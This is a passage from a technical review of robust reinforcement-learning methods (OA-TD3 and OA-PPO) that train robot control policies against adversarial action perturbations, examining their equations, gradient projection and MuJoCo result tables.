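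2. The algorithm draws 256 stored transitions, computes the next actions $a' = \mu'(s') + n$ with TD3's clipped smoothing noise, and updates the two ordinary critics as in TD3.
3. The worst-case critic moves towards a target of its own:

$$y_{\text{adv}} = r + \gamma(1-d)\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}'(s',a'+\delta)$$

4. Every second round, the algorithm computes one actor gradient from $Q_1$ and another from $Q_{\text{adv}}$, alters them if they conflict, and moves the actor along their average, weighted by $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. It then shifts all the target networks.

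The minimum in step 3 comes from a PGD search of 15 to 20 steps, and the actor's update needs a separate search. The two searches add about 22 to 30 critic gradients per environment step, which accounts for most of the extra training time. The step sizes in one search sum to exactly $\epsilon$, so a search that starts from zero can only just reach the edge of the allowed range. If it first moves in the wrong direction on some joint, it doesn't have enough steps left to reach the opposite edge.

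Step 2 adds the smoothing noise before the adversary chooses its push, so the adversary can respond to the noise, whereas the theorems assume that it chooses first. The noise can change each torque by up to 0.5, and the push can change it by another 0.2. The targets can therefore depend on torques 0.7 away from the actor's choice, which is more than a third of the full range. The printed algorithm also does not clip the perturbed action to between −1 and 1. If the code doesn't either, the search can pick torques that the motors can't produce and that never appear in the stored transitions.

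For the actor, write $g_n$ for the nominal gradient, which is TD3's usual one, and $g_r$ for the robust gradient:

$$g_r = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)+\delta^*}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\Big]$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the push that the search found, treated as a constant. The update uses the worst-case critic's slope at the pushed action to adjust the action the actor outputs before the push. Suppose the actor outputs a knee torque of 0.5 and the worst push reduces it to 0.3. If the critic's estimate rises with torque around 0.3, the actor learns to output slightly more than 0.5.

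### A critic without a twin

Unlike TD3's ordinary critics, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ has no twin to limit its overestimation. The actor may therefore learn to choose actions whose worst-case value $Q_{\text{adv}}$ overestimates, which would make a fragile policy look safe.

The minimum over $\delta$ counteracts overestimation. When several estimates contain random errors, the lowest one is usually too low. For example, if two pushes lead to equally good actions and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the lower estimate is too low by 0.5 on average. The Bellman target passes that error back to earlier states. The minimum also keeps the actor from exploiting a narrow false peak in $Q_{\text{adv}}$, because some allowed push leads off the peak. The actor could only benefit from an overestimate that covered every action within the adversary's reach.

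The estimates from $Q_{\text{adv}}$ therefore tend to be too low if the search for the worst push is thorough, and are too high if the search misses it. Nie and colleagues don't compare the estimates with measured returns under attack. Fujimoto and colleagues ran a similar check on DDPG.

A twin would also have a drawback, since it can add to underestimation. In the example with two pushes, also taking the minimum over two independent critics increases the average underestimate from 0.5 to 0.875. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in SAC, which also takes the lower of two critics' estimates. They argue that the critics disagree more when a learned adversary disturbs training, and that taking the minimum turns this disagreement into lasting underestimation. They keep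 both critics but penalize the squared difference between their estimates, scaled by the estimates' typical size. OA-TD3 collects its data without attacks, so twin worst-case critics might disagree less than theirs. But underestimation can be a problem even without an adversary, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) aims to correct it in TD3.

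Underestimation also varies with the noise in the critics' estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows, which steers TD3 toward states with less noisy value estimates, and they consider this a benefit. In $Q_{\text{adv}}$, the same effect would penalize unfamiliar actions whether or not they are physically dangerous, so the actor could avoid safe actions just because their value estimates are noisy.

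The effect of the missing twin critic probably depends on the task. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum over the two critics from ordinary TD3, Hopper's return fell from 3,305 to 1,837, but HalfCheetah's rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

### When the gradients conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. A small step along either one then lowers the other objective. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes from each gradient the component that points against the other. In OA-TD3, if $g_n \cdot g_r < 0$, the actor uses

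$$\tilde g_n = g_n - \frac{g_n\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r, \qquad \tilde g_r = g_r - \frac{g_n\cdot g_r}{\|g_n\|^2}\,g_n$$

and moves along $\omega\tilde g_n + (1-\omega)\tilde g_r$. If the gradients do not conflict, it uses them unchanged.

Suppose an actor with two weights has a nominal gradient of (1, 0) and a robust gradient of (−1.8, 2.4), with $\omega = 0.5$. The dot product is −1.8, so the gradients conflict. To first order, a small step along their plain average, (−0.4, 1.2), lowers the nominal objective at a rate of 0.4 and raises the worst-case objective at a rate of 3.6. Projection turns the nominal gradient into (0.64, 0.48) and the robust one into (0, 2.4). A step along the average of these, (0.32, 1.44), raises both objectives, the nominal at a rate of 0.32 and the worst-case at a rate of 2.88.

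This works for any $\omega$ between 0 and 1. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the original gradients, the nominal objective rises at a rate of $\omega\|g_n\|^2\sin^2\varphi$ and the worst-case objective at a rate of $(1-\omega)\|g_r\|^2\sin^2\varphi$. Neither rate can be negative. But the gradients are averages over a batch, so both objectives can still fall at particular states. OA-TD3 also passes the result to the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and the rescaled step can lower one of the objectives.

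Projection also changes the effect of $\omega$. In terms of the original gradients, the step in the example is $1.4\,g_n + 0.6\,g_r$, so the nominal objective has 70% of the weight even though $\omega$ is 0.5. Raising $\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.6 in this example increases that weight only from 69% to 72%. The extra weight goes mainly to whichever objective has the shorter gradient. Nie and colleagues do not report the gradients' lengths or how often they conflict, so it is unclear which objective gains from projection in practice.

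*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. Yu and colleagues prove that, with two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of their sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. Training stops at such a point because projection leaves nothing of either gradient. Training on a plain weighted average also settles where the gradients are exactly opposed, whatever the weight, so projected training could stop at a compromise that suits $\omega = 0.9$ when the user asked for 0.5. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare, because gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposed.

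Conflict between the gradients is also not harmful in itself. If the goal is to raise the evenly weighted mixture of the two objectives, the plain average of their gradients is by definition the direction in which it rises fastest. In the example, the plain and projected steps both raise the mixture at a rate of 1.6, but the projected step is 17% longer. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply. A step along the longer gradient then improves its own objective less than the slope suggests and harms the other objective more. They prove that a projected step beats a plain one if the conflict is strong enough given the difference in lengths, the curvature is high and the learning rate is large. Nobody has shown that OA-TD3's two objectives meet these conditions, so the case for projection rests on experiments.

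### Returns with and without attacks

Nie and colleagues trained OA-TD3 on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for a million steps and with at least 10 random seeds. They tuned $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.3, settling on an $\epsilon$ of 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other three robots. One of their baselines, TD3-Noise, is TD3 trained with uniform random noise on every action the robot executes. They tuned the strength of this noise between 0.05 and 0.20. The table gives returns with the reported standard errors.

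| Task and test | TD3 | TD3-Noise | OA-TD3 | OA-TD3 without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, nominal | 5,548 ± 815 | 5,330 ± 276 | 6,228 ± 106 | 5,587 ± 299 |
| Ant, Min-Q | 3,435 ± 418 | 3,283 ± 429 | 4,928 ± 360 | 4,565 ± 281 |
| Ant, Min-OA-Q | 719 ± 529 | 2,130 ± 456 | 2,853 ± 383 | 2,127 ± 455 |
| Walker2d, nominal | 3,953 ± 358 | 3,830 ± 417 | 4,725 ± 151 | 4,227 ± 480 |
| Walker2d, Min-Q | 1,938 ± 438 | 3,189 ± 370 | 4,006 ± 383 | 3,940 ± 582 |
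| Walker2d, Min-OA-Q | 740 ± 281 | 1,064 ± 384 | 1,172 ± 317 | 1,068 ± 392 |
| Hopper, nominal | 3,155 ± 437 | 2,887 ± 630 | 3,618 ± 78 | 3,073 ± 614 |
| Hopper, Min-Q | 1,110 ± 176 | 1,149 ± 380 | 2,554 ± 342 | 1,025 ± 257 |
| Hopper, Min-OA-Q | 621 ± 50 | 778 ± 152 | 914 ± 147 | 812 ± 75 |
| HalfCheetah, nominal | 9,745 ± 663 | 11,167 ± 204 | 12,088 ± 161 | 10,458 ± 277 |
| HalfCheetah, Min-Q | 5,984 ± 221 | 6,379 ± 326 | 7,786 ± 437 | 6,436 ± 429 |
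| HalfCheetah, Min-OA-Q | 2,941 ± 416 | 2,902 ± 514 | 3,228 ± 424 | 2,954 ± 487 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every row and under the two random tests. The gaps are easier to judge in units of combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A lead of less than two combined standard errors is weak evidence.

| OA-TD3's lead, in combined standard errors | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
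|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over TD3, nominal | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Over TD3, Min-Q | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Over TD3, Min-OA-Q | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Over TD3-Noise, nominal | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Over TD3-Noise, Min-Q | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Over TD3-Noise, Min-OA-Q | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

OA-TD3 shows its clearest gains over TD3 under Min-Q, the attack that uses an ordinary critic. Under Min-OA-Q, the attack that matches OA-TD3's own objective, it shows a clear gain only on Ant. TD3-Noise, which uses no third critic and no search, scores within about one combined standard error of OA-TD3 on every robot under Min-OA-Q.

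Some of the stated errors look too large to be standard errors. Hopper's nominal return without projection is 3,073 ± 614. With ten runs, a standard error of 614 implies a standard deviation of about 1,940 between runs. If returns are non-negative, at least one run must then have scored above 4,170, but the highest Hopper average in the whole table is 3,618. The numbers after the ± may be standard deviations instead. If they are, and each row has ten runs, every lead in the second table should be about 3.2 times larger, which raises Ant's nominal gain from 0.8 to 2.6 but leaves the order of the leads unchanged.

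A policy can also have a higher return under attack because its nominal return is higher. On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 keeps 27% of its nominal return under Min-OA-Q, the strongest attack, while standard TD3 keeps 30%. OA-TD3 scores higher under this attack because it has learned to run faster. On Ant, OA-TD3 does keep a larger share, 46% compared with 13% for TD3.

How much projection helps under attack depends on the robot. Under the Min-Q attack on Hopper, OA-TD3 without projection does no better than standard TD3, and adding projection raises the return from 1,025 to 2,554. On Walker2d under the same attack, projection makes almost no difference. It makes nominal returns more consistent on all four robots, most of all on Hopper, where the stated error falls from 614 to 78.

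### Varying the strength of the adversary

Nie and colleagues also trained Walker2d policies with different values of $\epsilon$ and attacked all of them at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Training values between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best results. Those near 0.20 did better under the random tests, and those near 0.25 did better under Min-Q and Min-OA-Q. Training against a slightly stronger adversary than the one used in testing may compensate for a search that doesn't find the worst perturbation.

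In another test they fixed the training strength at 0.2 and varied the attack. These are the Walker2d returns, for which they give no errors:

| Attack strength | TD3, Min-Q | OA-TD3, Min-Q | TD3, Min-OA-Q | OA-TD3, Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,576 | 4,709 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 1,938 | 4,006 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 960 | 2,318 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 941 | 95 | 351 |

Under the Min-OA-Q attack, OA-TD3's lead over TD3 is largest at $\epsilon = 0.1$, half the strength it was trained against. There it keeps 87% of its nominal return, while TD3 keeps 63%. At 0.2, OA-TD3 scores 1,172, not much more than a robot would score by standing still. So on this robot, training at $\epsilon = 0.2$ protected well against the strongest attack at 0.1 but gave little protection at 0.2.

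In the sweep over $\omega$, 0.6 suited weak disturbances and 0.4 suited strong ones. These results do not transfer directly to a version without projection, because projection changes the effective weights of the two objectives.

### Why nominal return might rise

OA-TD3 has a higher nominal return than TD3 on all four robots, and its gain of 2,343 points on HalfCheetah is hard to dismiss as noise. This is surprising, because training for the worst case is normally expected to lower nominal return somewhat. Nie and colleagues themselves describe worst-case and nominal performance as contradictory objectives to some extent, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports a fundamental tension between them in practical policy-gradient methods.

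Nie and colleagues did not handicap their TD3 baseline. Its scores are close to those listed by CleanRL, the code library they built it on, which are 9,450 for HalfCheetah, 3,852 for Walker2d and 3,162 for Hopper. But Fujimoto and colleagues' original code averaged 4,565 on Walker2d over its last ten evaluations, on an older version of the task. OA-TD3 scored only slightly higher, at 4,725, so much of its Walker2d gain over the baseline could come from a difference between implementations. This would not explain the HalfCheetah gain, because the original code scored 9,533 there. No independent re-run is available to resolve the question, since the benchmark of Chen and colleagues does not include OA-TD3.

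Tuning could also have helped, because Nie and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ for each task while standard TD3 ran mostly on default settings. Some of the advantage from tuning is luck. If they had tried ten equally good settings, the best would on average have looked about 1.5 standard errors better than it was, which is roughly 250 points on HalfCheetah. The gain there was nine times as large, so this kind of luck can't explain it, though real benefits from tuning might explain more.

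A more interesting possibility is that a robust policy collects better data. Exploration noise disturbs the robot throughout training, and a policy that tolerates disturbance will fall less often and so collect data from more of each episode. Nie and colleagues illustrate such tolerance with a ball moving under two forces in a maze, where OA-TD3's path keeps a safe distance from the walls and TD3's runs close to them. On this explanation, gains should be largest for robots whose episodes end when they fall, but the clearest gain of the four is for HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to full length.

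The worst-case critic might instead stop the actor from exploiting errors in the ordinary critics, since an action must now have a high estimated value across a range of pushes. If that were enough, OA-TD3 without projection should also beat TD3, because it has the same third critic, but its nominal returns differ from TD3's by +39 on Ant, +274 on Walker2d, −82 on Hopper and +713 on HalfCheetah, all within one combined standard error. Extra pessimism is also unlikely to help on HalfCheetah, where ordinary TD3 did slightly better without taking the minimum of its twin critics.

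The best clue to OA-TD3's gain on HalfCheetah comes from TD3-Noise, which uses random noise and no adversary. It raises nominal return there by 1,422 points, about 60% of OA-TD3's gain. On the other three robots, the noise slightly lowers nominal return. Standard TD3 may tend to settle on a poor way of running on HalfCheetah, and various changes to training may help it find a better one. In that case, training for robustness is only one of several ways to get the gain.

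The remaining component, projection, adds 1,630 points on HalfCheetah and about 500 to 640 on each of the other tasks. The gain might come from preventing harmful steps, as Yu and colleagues intend, or simply from giving the nominal objective more weight. More weight alone could bring the policy back to TD3's level but should not take it far beyond, so the third critic presumably also contributes on HalfCheetah. The ablation can't separate these effects, because Nie and colleagues kept mostly the same settings when they removed projection. A fairer comparison would retune $\omega$ without projection and include values above 0.6.

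Setting $\epsilon$ to zero in training would be a more direct test. $Q_{\text{adv}}$ would then be an ordinary critic without a twin, and the actor would still learn from both critics and project their gradients when they conflict. If HalfCheetah's return still rose to about 12,000, robustness would not be the cause of the increase. Nie and colleagues do not describe such a run.

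## Adding a worst-case critic to PPO

PPO's critic $V(s)$ does not take the action as an input, so Nie and colleagues build OA-PPO by adding a second, worst-case critic $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$. They train it on PPO's fresh rollouts and mix its estimates into the advantage before the clipping step.

### One iteration

1. The current policy runs for 2,048 steps with no adversary acting, and the algorithm records $(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1},d_t)$.
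2. It computes the advantage estimates $\hat A_t$ from $V$ and then refits $V$, as in ordinary PPO.
3. It moves the worst-case critic by least squares towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma(1-d_t)\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1},\,a_{t+1}+\delta), \qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi(s_{t+1})$$

4. For each recorded action, a PGD search finds the push $\delta_t^*$ that minimizes $Q_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_t+\delta)$. The mixed signal is

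$$\tilde A_t = \omega\,\hat A_t + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t^*)$$

5. The actor maximizes PPO's clipped objective with $\tilde A_t$ in place of $\hat A_t$, and the algorithm discards the batch.

The printed pseudocode differs from these steps in two places. Its target contains $Q_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1}+\delta)$, with no action, so the push would alter the robot's state instead of its torques. Its last line minimizes the clipped objective, while the equation in the main text maximizes it. Minimizing it would make good actions less likely. The PGD formula also has the wrong sign, as noted earlier. These look like typesetting errors, since the surrounding text describes the right operations. The public record of the paper by Nie and colleagues lists only one version, from July 2025, and no correction.

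The pseudocode trains $Q_{\text{adv}}$ only on new rollouts, so it gets 2,048 transitions at a time, while OA-TD3's critic draws on up to a million. Unlike PPO's actor, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ could also learn from older rollouts, because its target recomputes the next action.

On the other hand, OA-PPO's data covers strong pushes better than OA-TD3's. In CleanRL's *ppo_continuous_action.py*, which OA-PPO extends, the policy starts with a standard deviation of 1 on every torque. A push of 0.2 is a fifth of that, but twice the standard deviation of OA-TD3's exploration noise. The critic therefore has to extrapolate less, at least until training narrows the policy's spread.

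PPO's Gaussian can also output torques beyond the motors' limits of −1 and 1. The code clips them just before execution but stores the unclipped action (*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, ICLR Blog Track, 2022). If the adversary's push is added before the clip, a push of −0.2 has no effect on a policy that outputs 1.2, because the motor delivers 1 either way. TD3's actor cannot cancel a push this way because its output never exceeds the limits. Nie and colleagues do not say whether the push is added before or after the clip, so some of a PPO policy's apparent robustness could come from outputting torques beyond the motors' limits.

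### An advantage plus a value

The mixed signal adds two different kinds of quantity. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at that state, so it is centred near zero. $Q_{\text{adv}}$ estimates a whole discounted return, which is about 200 for a robot that earns 2 points per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\omega = 0.5$ and a $Q_{\text{adv}}$ of 200, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a mixed signal of 100.5, and an action with an advantage of −1 gets 99.5. Both signals are large and positive, so PPO tries to make both actions more likely.

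On average, this does no harm at the start of an update. Split the worst-case term into $b(s)$, its average over the policy's actions at state $s$, and a remainder that depends on the action. At the old policy, the gradient contributed by $b(s)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\int\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,da = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

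Action probabilities sum to one, so any part of the update that pushes them all up equally cancels out. Only the part that depends on the action remains, and it carries the information about robustness.

The cancellation holds for the average over all possible actions, but a batch contains only some of them. Suppose the policy for one torque is Gaussian, and let $x$ be the number of standard deviations by which the sampled torque exceeds the mean. Let the useful part of the mixed signal equal $x$ and the offset equal $c$. Each sample's gradient for the policy's mean is then proportional to $x(x+c)$, which has an average of 1 and a variance of $2+c^2$. With no offset, the gradient estimated from a minibatch of 64 has a standard error of 0.18, compared with a true value of 1. With $c = 100$, the standard error is 12.5, and even using the full batch of 2,048 would reduce it only to 2.2.

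PPO subtracts $V(s)$ in its own advantage to reduce variance. *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients* (2021) fits other baselines in place of the value function to reduce it further. OA-PPO's worst-case term has no baseline.

### What clipping does to the offset

After the first gradient step, the offset also changes the average gradient. Whether PPO's clip removes a sample's gradient depends on the sample's probability ratio $\rho$ and the sign of its advantage, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes. A large positive offset makes every advantage positive, so the lower limit of 0.8 never applies.

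In a state with two actions, suppose the old policy chooses the good one 10% of the time, with an advantage of 9, and the bad one 90% of the time, with an advantage of −1. The average advantage is zero, as it should be. Under ordinary PPO with $\kappa = 0.2$, the good action's term in the objective stops increasing once its probability reaches 12%. The bad action's term keeps increasing until its probability falls to 72%, so the objective rises until the good action's probability reaches 28%.

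Adding 100 to both advantages makes them 109 and 99 without changing the preference between the actions. Once the good action's probability passes 12%, its term is flat, while the bad action's term still increases with the bad action's probability. The objective therefore peaks at 12% and falls steeply after that, so maximizing it changes the policy much less than it did before the shift.

When the offset $c$ is the same everywhere and large enough to make all signals positive, its whole effect on the objective is

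$$c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho,\,1+\kappa)\big] = c - c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\rho-1-\kappa,\,0)\big],$$

with the average taken over the old policy's actions. The offset is therefore a penalty on any action whose probability has risen by more than 20%. It does not favor wrong actions, but it holds the new policy close to the old one. In ordinary PPO the clip affects only a small fraction of samples, according to *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients*. With a noisy gradient moving the probabilities about, the fraction could be larger.

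### Where the normalization goes

Most PPO code rescales the advantages. CleanRL, for example, subtracts the minibatch mean and divides by the minibatch standard deviation just before computing the clipped loss. ICLR Blog Track cites a large ablation study that found this has little effect on performance in ordinary PPO. In OA-PPO, however, it matters a great deal whether the code rescales before or after mixing.

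Suppose that $Q_{\text{adv}}$ averages 150 in half the states of a minibatch, where the robot is off balance, and 250 in the other half. Within a state, let both the advantage and $Q_{\text{adv}}$ vary by about 1 from action to action. CleanRL also divides rewards by a running standard deviation of the discounted return, here taken to be 50. With $\omega = 0.5$, the parts of the mixed signal have these sizes:

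| Treatment of the mixture | Nominal advantage of 1 | Worst-case difference of 1 | Offset from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 or 125 |
| Scaled rewards only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5 or 2.5 |
| Normalized after mixing | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1 or 1 |
| Scaled rewards, advantage normalized before mixing | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.5 or 2.5 |

Scaling the rewards shrinks everything equally, so it doesn't help. Normalizing after mixing subtracts the same number from every sample in the minibatch, which removes the average offset but leaves the difference between states, and that difference is 50 times as large as the useful parts. Normalizing only the advantage gives the nominal objective 50 times the weight of the robust one, regardless of the value of $\omega$.

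The example somewhat exaggerates the damage, because real advantage estimates in ordinary PPO already contain noise from the actions and events that follow.

Nie and colleagues do not mention normalizing the mixture and do not link to their code. They kept most of PPO's settings, and the simplest change to CleanRL's file would put the mixture where the advantages were, just before normalization, so the third row of the table is the most likely case. The learning curves are also evidence against a raw mixture with a large offset. OA-PPO matched PPO's nominal return after 978,000 of two million steps on Walker2d and after 1.48 million on Ant, which would be unlikely if the gradient were mostly noise.

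A cleaner version would subtract $b(s)$ at each state. A small network could learn $b(s)$ by predicting $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*)$ from the state alone, using values that step 4 already computes. This would need no further PGD searches, and $\omega$ would weight two quantities of the same kind.

### Returns with and without attacks

Nie and colleagues compared OA-PPO with standard PPO, PPO-Noise and PPO-Min-Q. PPO-Noise is the PPO counterpart of TD3-Noise, with its noise tuned over the same range. PPO-Min-Q is OA-PPO with an ordinary Q-function in place of $Q_{\text{adv}}$. They used the same $\epsilon$ for each robot as in the TD3 experiments. The returns below are averages over 10 seeds and 100 episodes, with standard errors.

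| Task and test | PPO | PPO-Noise | PPO-Min-Q | OA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, nominal | 2,964 ± 232 | 2,760 ± 361 | 2,803 ± 228 | 3,135 ± 245 |
| Ant, random | 2,429 ± 242 | 2,387 ± 379 | 2,381 ± 357 | 2,588 ± 225 |
| Ant, biggest | 1,876 ± 250 | 1,753 ± 288 | 1,620 ± 252 | 1,961 ± 139 |
| Ant, Min-Q | 540 ± 205 | 764 ± 219 | 578 ± 204 | 890 ± 241 |
| Ant, Min-OA-Q | −114 ± 217 | 58 ± 192 | −40 ± 178 | 523 ± 210 |
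| Walker2d, nominal | 4,324 ± 351 | 4,366 ± 202 | 3,993 ± 336 | 4,705 ± 283 |
| Walker2d, random | 4,283 ± 320 | 4,393 ± 171 | 3,822 ± 298 | 4,650 ± 172 |
| Walker2d, biggest | 3,992 ± 267 | 4,179 ± 270 | 3,596 ± 493 | 4,538 ± 144 |
| Walker2d, Min-Q | 2,511 ± 370 | 2,621 ± 446 | 2,501 ± 357 | 3,291 ± 393 |
| Walker2d, Min-OA-Q | 1,319 ± 425 | 899 ± 73 | 1,415 ± 356 | 1,936 ± 381 |
| Hopper, nominal | 3,180 ± 214 | 3,108 ± 357 | 3,240 ± 173 | 3,413 ± 208 |
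| Hopper, random | 2,916 ± 329 | 2,951 ± 324 | 3,044 ± 238 | 3,379 ± 159 |
| Hopper, biggest | 2,713 ± 223 | 2,668 ± 336 | 2,921 ± 159 | 3,244 ± 212 |
| Hopper, Min-Q | 1,551 ± 388 | 2,092 ± 349 | 2,397 ± 302 | 2,967 ± 251 |
| Hopper, Min-OA-Q | 1,473 ± 170 | 1,773 ± 192 | 1,852 ± 169 | 2,575 ± 144 |

OA-PPO has the highest average in every row. In combined standard errors, its leads are:

| OA-PPO's lead | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper |
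|---|---|---|---|
| Over PPO, nominal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Over PPO, Min-Q | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Over PPO, Min-OA-Q | 2.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Over PPO-Noise, Min-OA-Q | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Over PPO-Min-Q, Min-OA-Q | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

In the text, Nie and colleagues highlight Walker2d under Min-OA-Q, where OA-PPO scores 1,936 and the best baseline, PPO-Min-Q, scores 1,415. That is a gain of 36.8%, but the gap of 521 is only one combined standard error. Hopper gives much better evidence. OA-PPO keeps 75% of its nominal return there under the strongest attack, while PPO keeps 46%, so OA-PPO's advantage doesn't come only from a higher nominal return.

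Results on Ant fall in between. Under Min-OA-Q, standard PPO gets a negative return, while OA-PPO gets 523, a sixth of its nominal return. The OA-PPO policy is less fragile than the standard one but still far from usable.

The leads in nominal return are all smaller than one combined standard error. They rule out a large loss on these robots but don't show a gain like OA-TD3's on HalfCheetah. The PPO experiments include no returns under attack for HalfCheetah, so we can't check whether that gain carries over to PPO.

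The PPO baseline seems fair because it scores higher than CleanRL's own PPO, which ICLR Blog Track lists at about 2,685 on Hopper and 3,753 on Walker2d after two million steps. PPO's score also depends heavily on the code. ICLR Blog Track lists published HalfCheetah scores from about 1,700 to over 9,600 across libraries, though with different amounts of training.

PPO-Noise never differs from standard PPO by more than about 1.2 combined standard errors. Random noise nearly matched the worst-case critic for TD3 under Min-OA-Q, but it fails here, perhaps because PPO already trains with plenty of noise. Even at 0.2, the top of the tuned range, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is slightly more than TD3's exploration noise of 0.1 but small compared with the spread PPO starts with.

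### What PPO-Min-Q isolates

PPO-Min-Q keeps OA-PPO's extra critic, PGD search and mixed signal. The only intended change is that the critic's target has no minimum, so it ignores later attacks. The difference between PPO-Min-Q and OA-PPO should therefore measure the value of training against an adversary that plans ahead.

Planning ahead seems to matter on Hopper. PPO-Min-Q raises the return under Min-Q from PPO's 1,551 to 2,397, a gain of 1.7 combined standard errors, which suggests that preparing for single pushes helps a little. Under Min-OA-Q, PPO-Min-Q reaches only 1,852, while OA-PPO reaches 2,575. On Ant and Walker2d, PPO-Min-Q is no better than PPO under either attack. If the three robots count as independent experiments, OA-PPO's leads over PPO-Min-Q under Min-OA-Q combine to about 3.6 standard errors. This is decent evidence for the worst-case target, though the Walker2d result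 alone would not be.

Some of that lead could have other causes. Nie and colleagues gave PPO-Min-Q the same settings as OA-PPO, and may have chosen $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ to suit the worst-case critic. An ordinary Q-function also assumes no future attacks, so it is larger than $Q_{\text{adv}}$ and probably adds a larger offset to the mixed signal. Part of PPO-Min-Q's deficit might therefore come from extra gradient noise. Its nominal return on Walker2d is 331 points below PPO's, which fits this explanation but is well within the errors. Subtracting a per-state baseline from both critics would show whether the offset contributes to the deficit.

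The definition of PPO-Min-Q also contains an error. In the printed formula, the push minimizes $Q_{\text{adv}}$, a critic the method is not supposed to have. Presumably the push actually minimizes the ordinary Q-function. If the code followed the formula, PPO-Min-Q would have trained both critics, and the comparison would test only how a push is scored, not how it is chosen.

### Can PPO do without gradient projection?

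OA-TD3 projects its two gradients when they conflict, and OA-PPO does not. Nie and colleagues explain that such conflicts exist only in deterministic policy-gradient methods, which makes projection unnecessary for PPO. The algebra does not support this. At the start of an update, the gradient of OA-PPO's objective is

$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_t+\delta_t^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

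This is a nominal gradient plus a robust one, the same weighted sum that OA-TD3 uses without projection. The two gradients can conflict just as easily as in OA-TD3, but the conflict is hidden because OA-PPO adds the signals before differentiating and never computes the gradients separately. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 but a worst-case value 2 below the average for its state. At $\omega = 0.5$ the two signals cancel, and the actor learns nothing from that sample about either objective.

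A better argument for leaving projection out is that PPO takes small steps. Yu and colleagues showed that projection helps when the learning rate is large and the objective curves sharply, but PPO's clip discourages large policy changes. Projection also might not work well here, because with a large state offset in $Q_{\text{adv}}$, the robust gradient from a minibatch of 64 is mostly noise, and the sign of its dot product with the nominal gradient would be nearly random.

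A simple experiment could test this question by removing the offset, computing the two gradients separately, and recording how often they conflict. Nie and colleagues do not report this measurement or any OA-PPO run with projection. The extra backward pass would take little compute, since the actor in CleanRL's code has only two hidden layers of 64 units.

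## Defences against perturbed observations

OA-TD3 and OA-PPO defend against an adversary that alters actions before they reach the motors. Most published defences for PPO deal with an adversary that alters what the policy observes. This adversary can affect the robot only by changing which action the policy chooses. The policy can therefore be made more robust by reducing its response to small changes in its observations, as well as by choosing actions that leave room for error.

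The motor with a circuit breaker illustrates both. Suppose a controller normally sets the power to 0.8, and a sensor error can shift that setting by up to 0.2. The worst-case value is 0.9, as it was under action attacks. If training makes the controller less sensitive, so that the same error shifts the setting by at most 0.05, the power stays between 0.75 and 0.85 and the breaker never trips. The worst-case value rises to $0.75/(1-0.9) = 7.5$, compared with 4.5 for a sensitive controller that chooses 0.65.

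### A false state in an unchanged world

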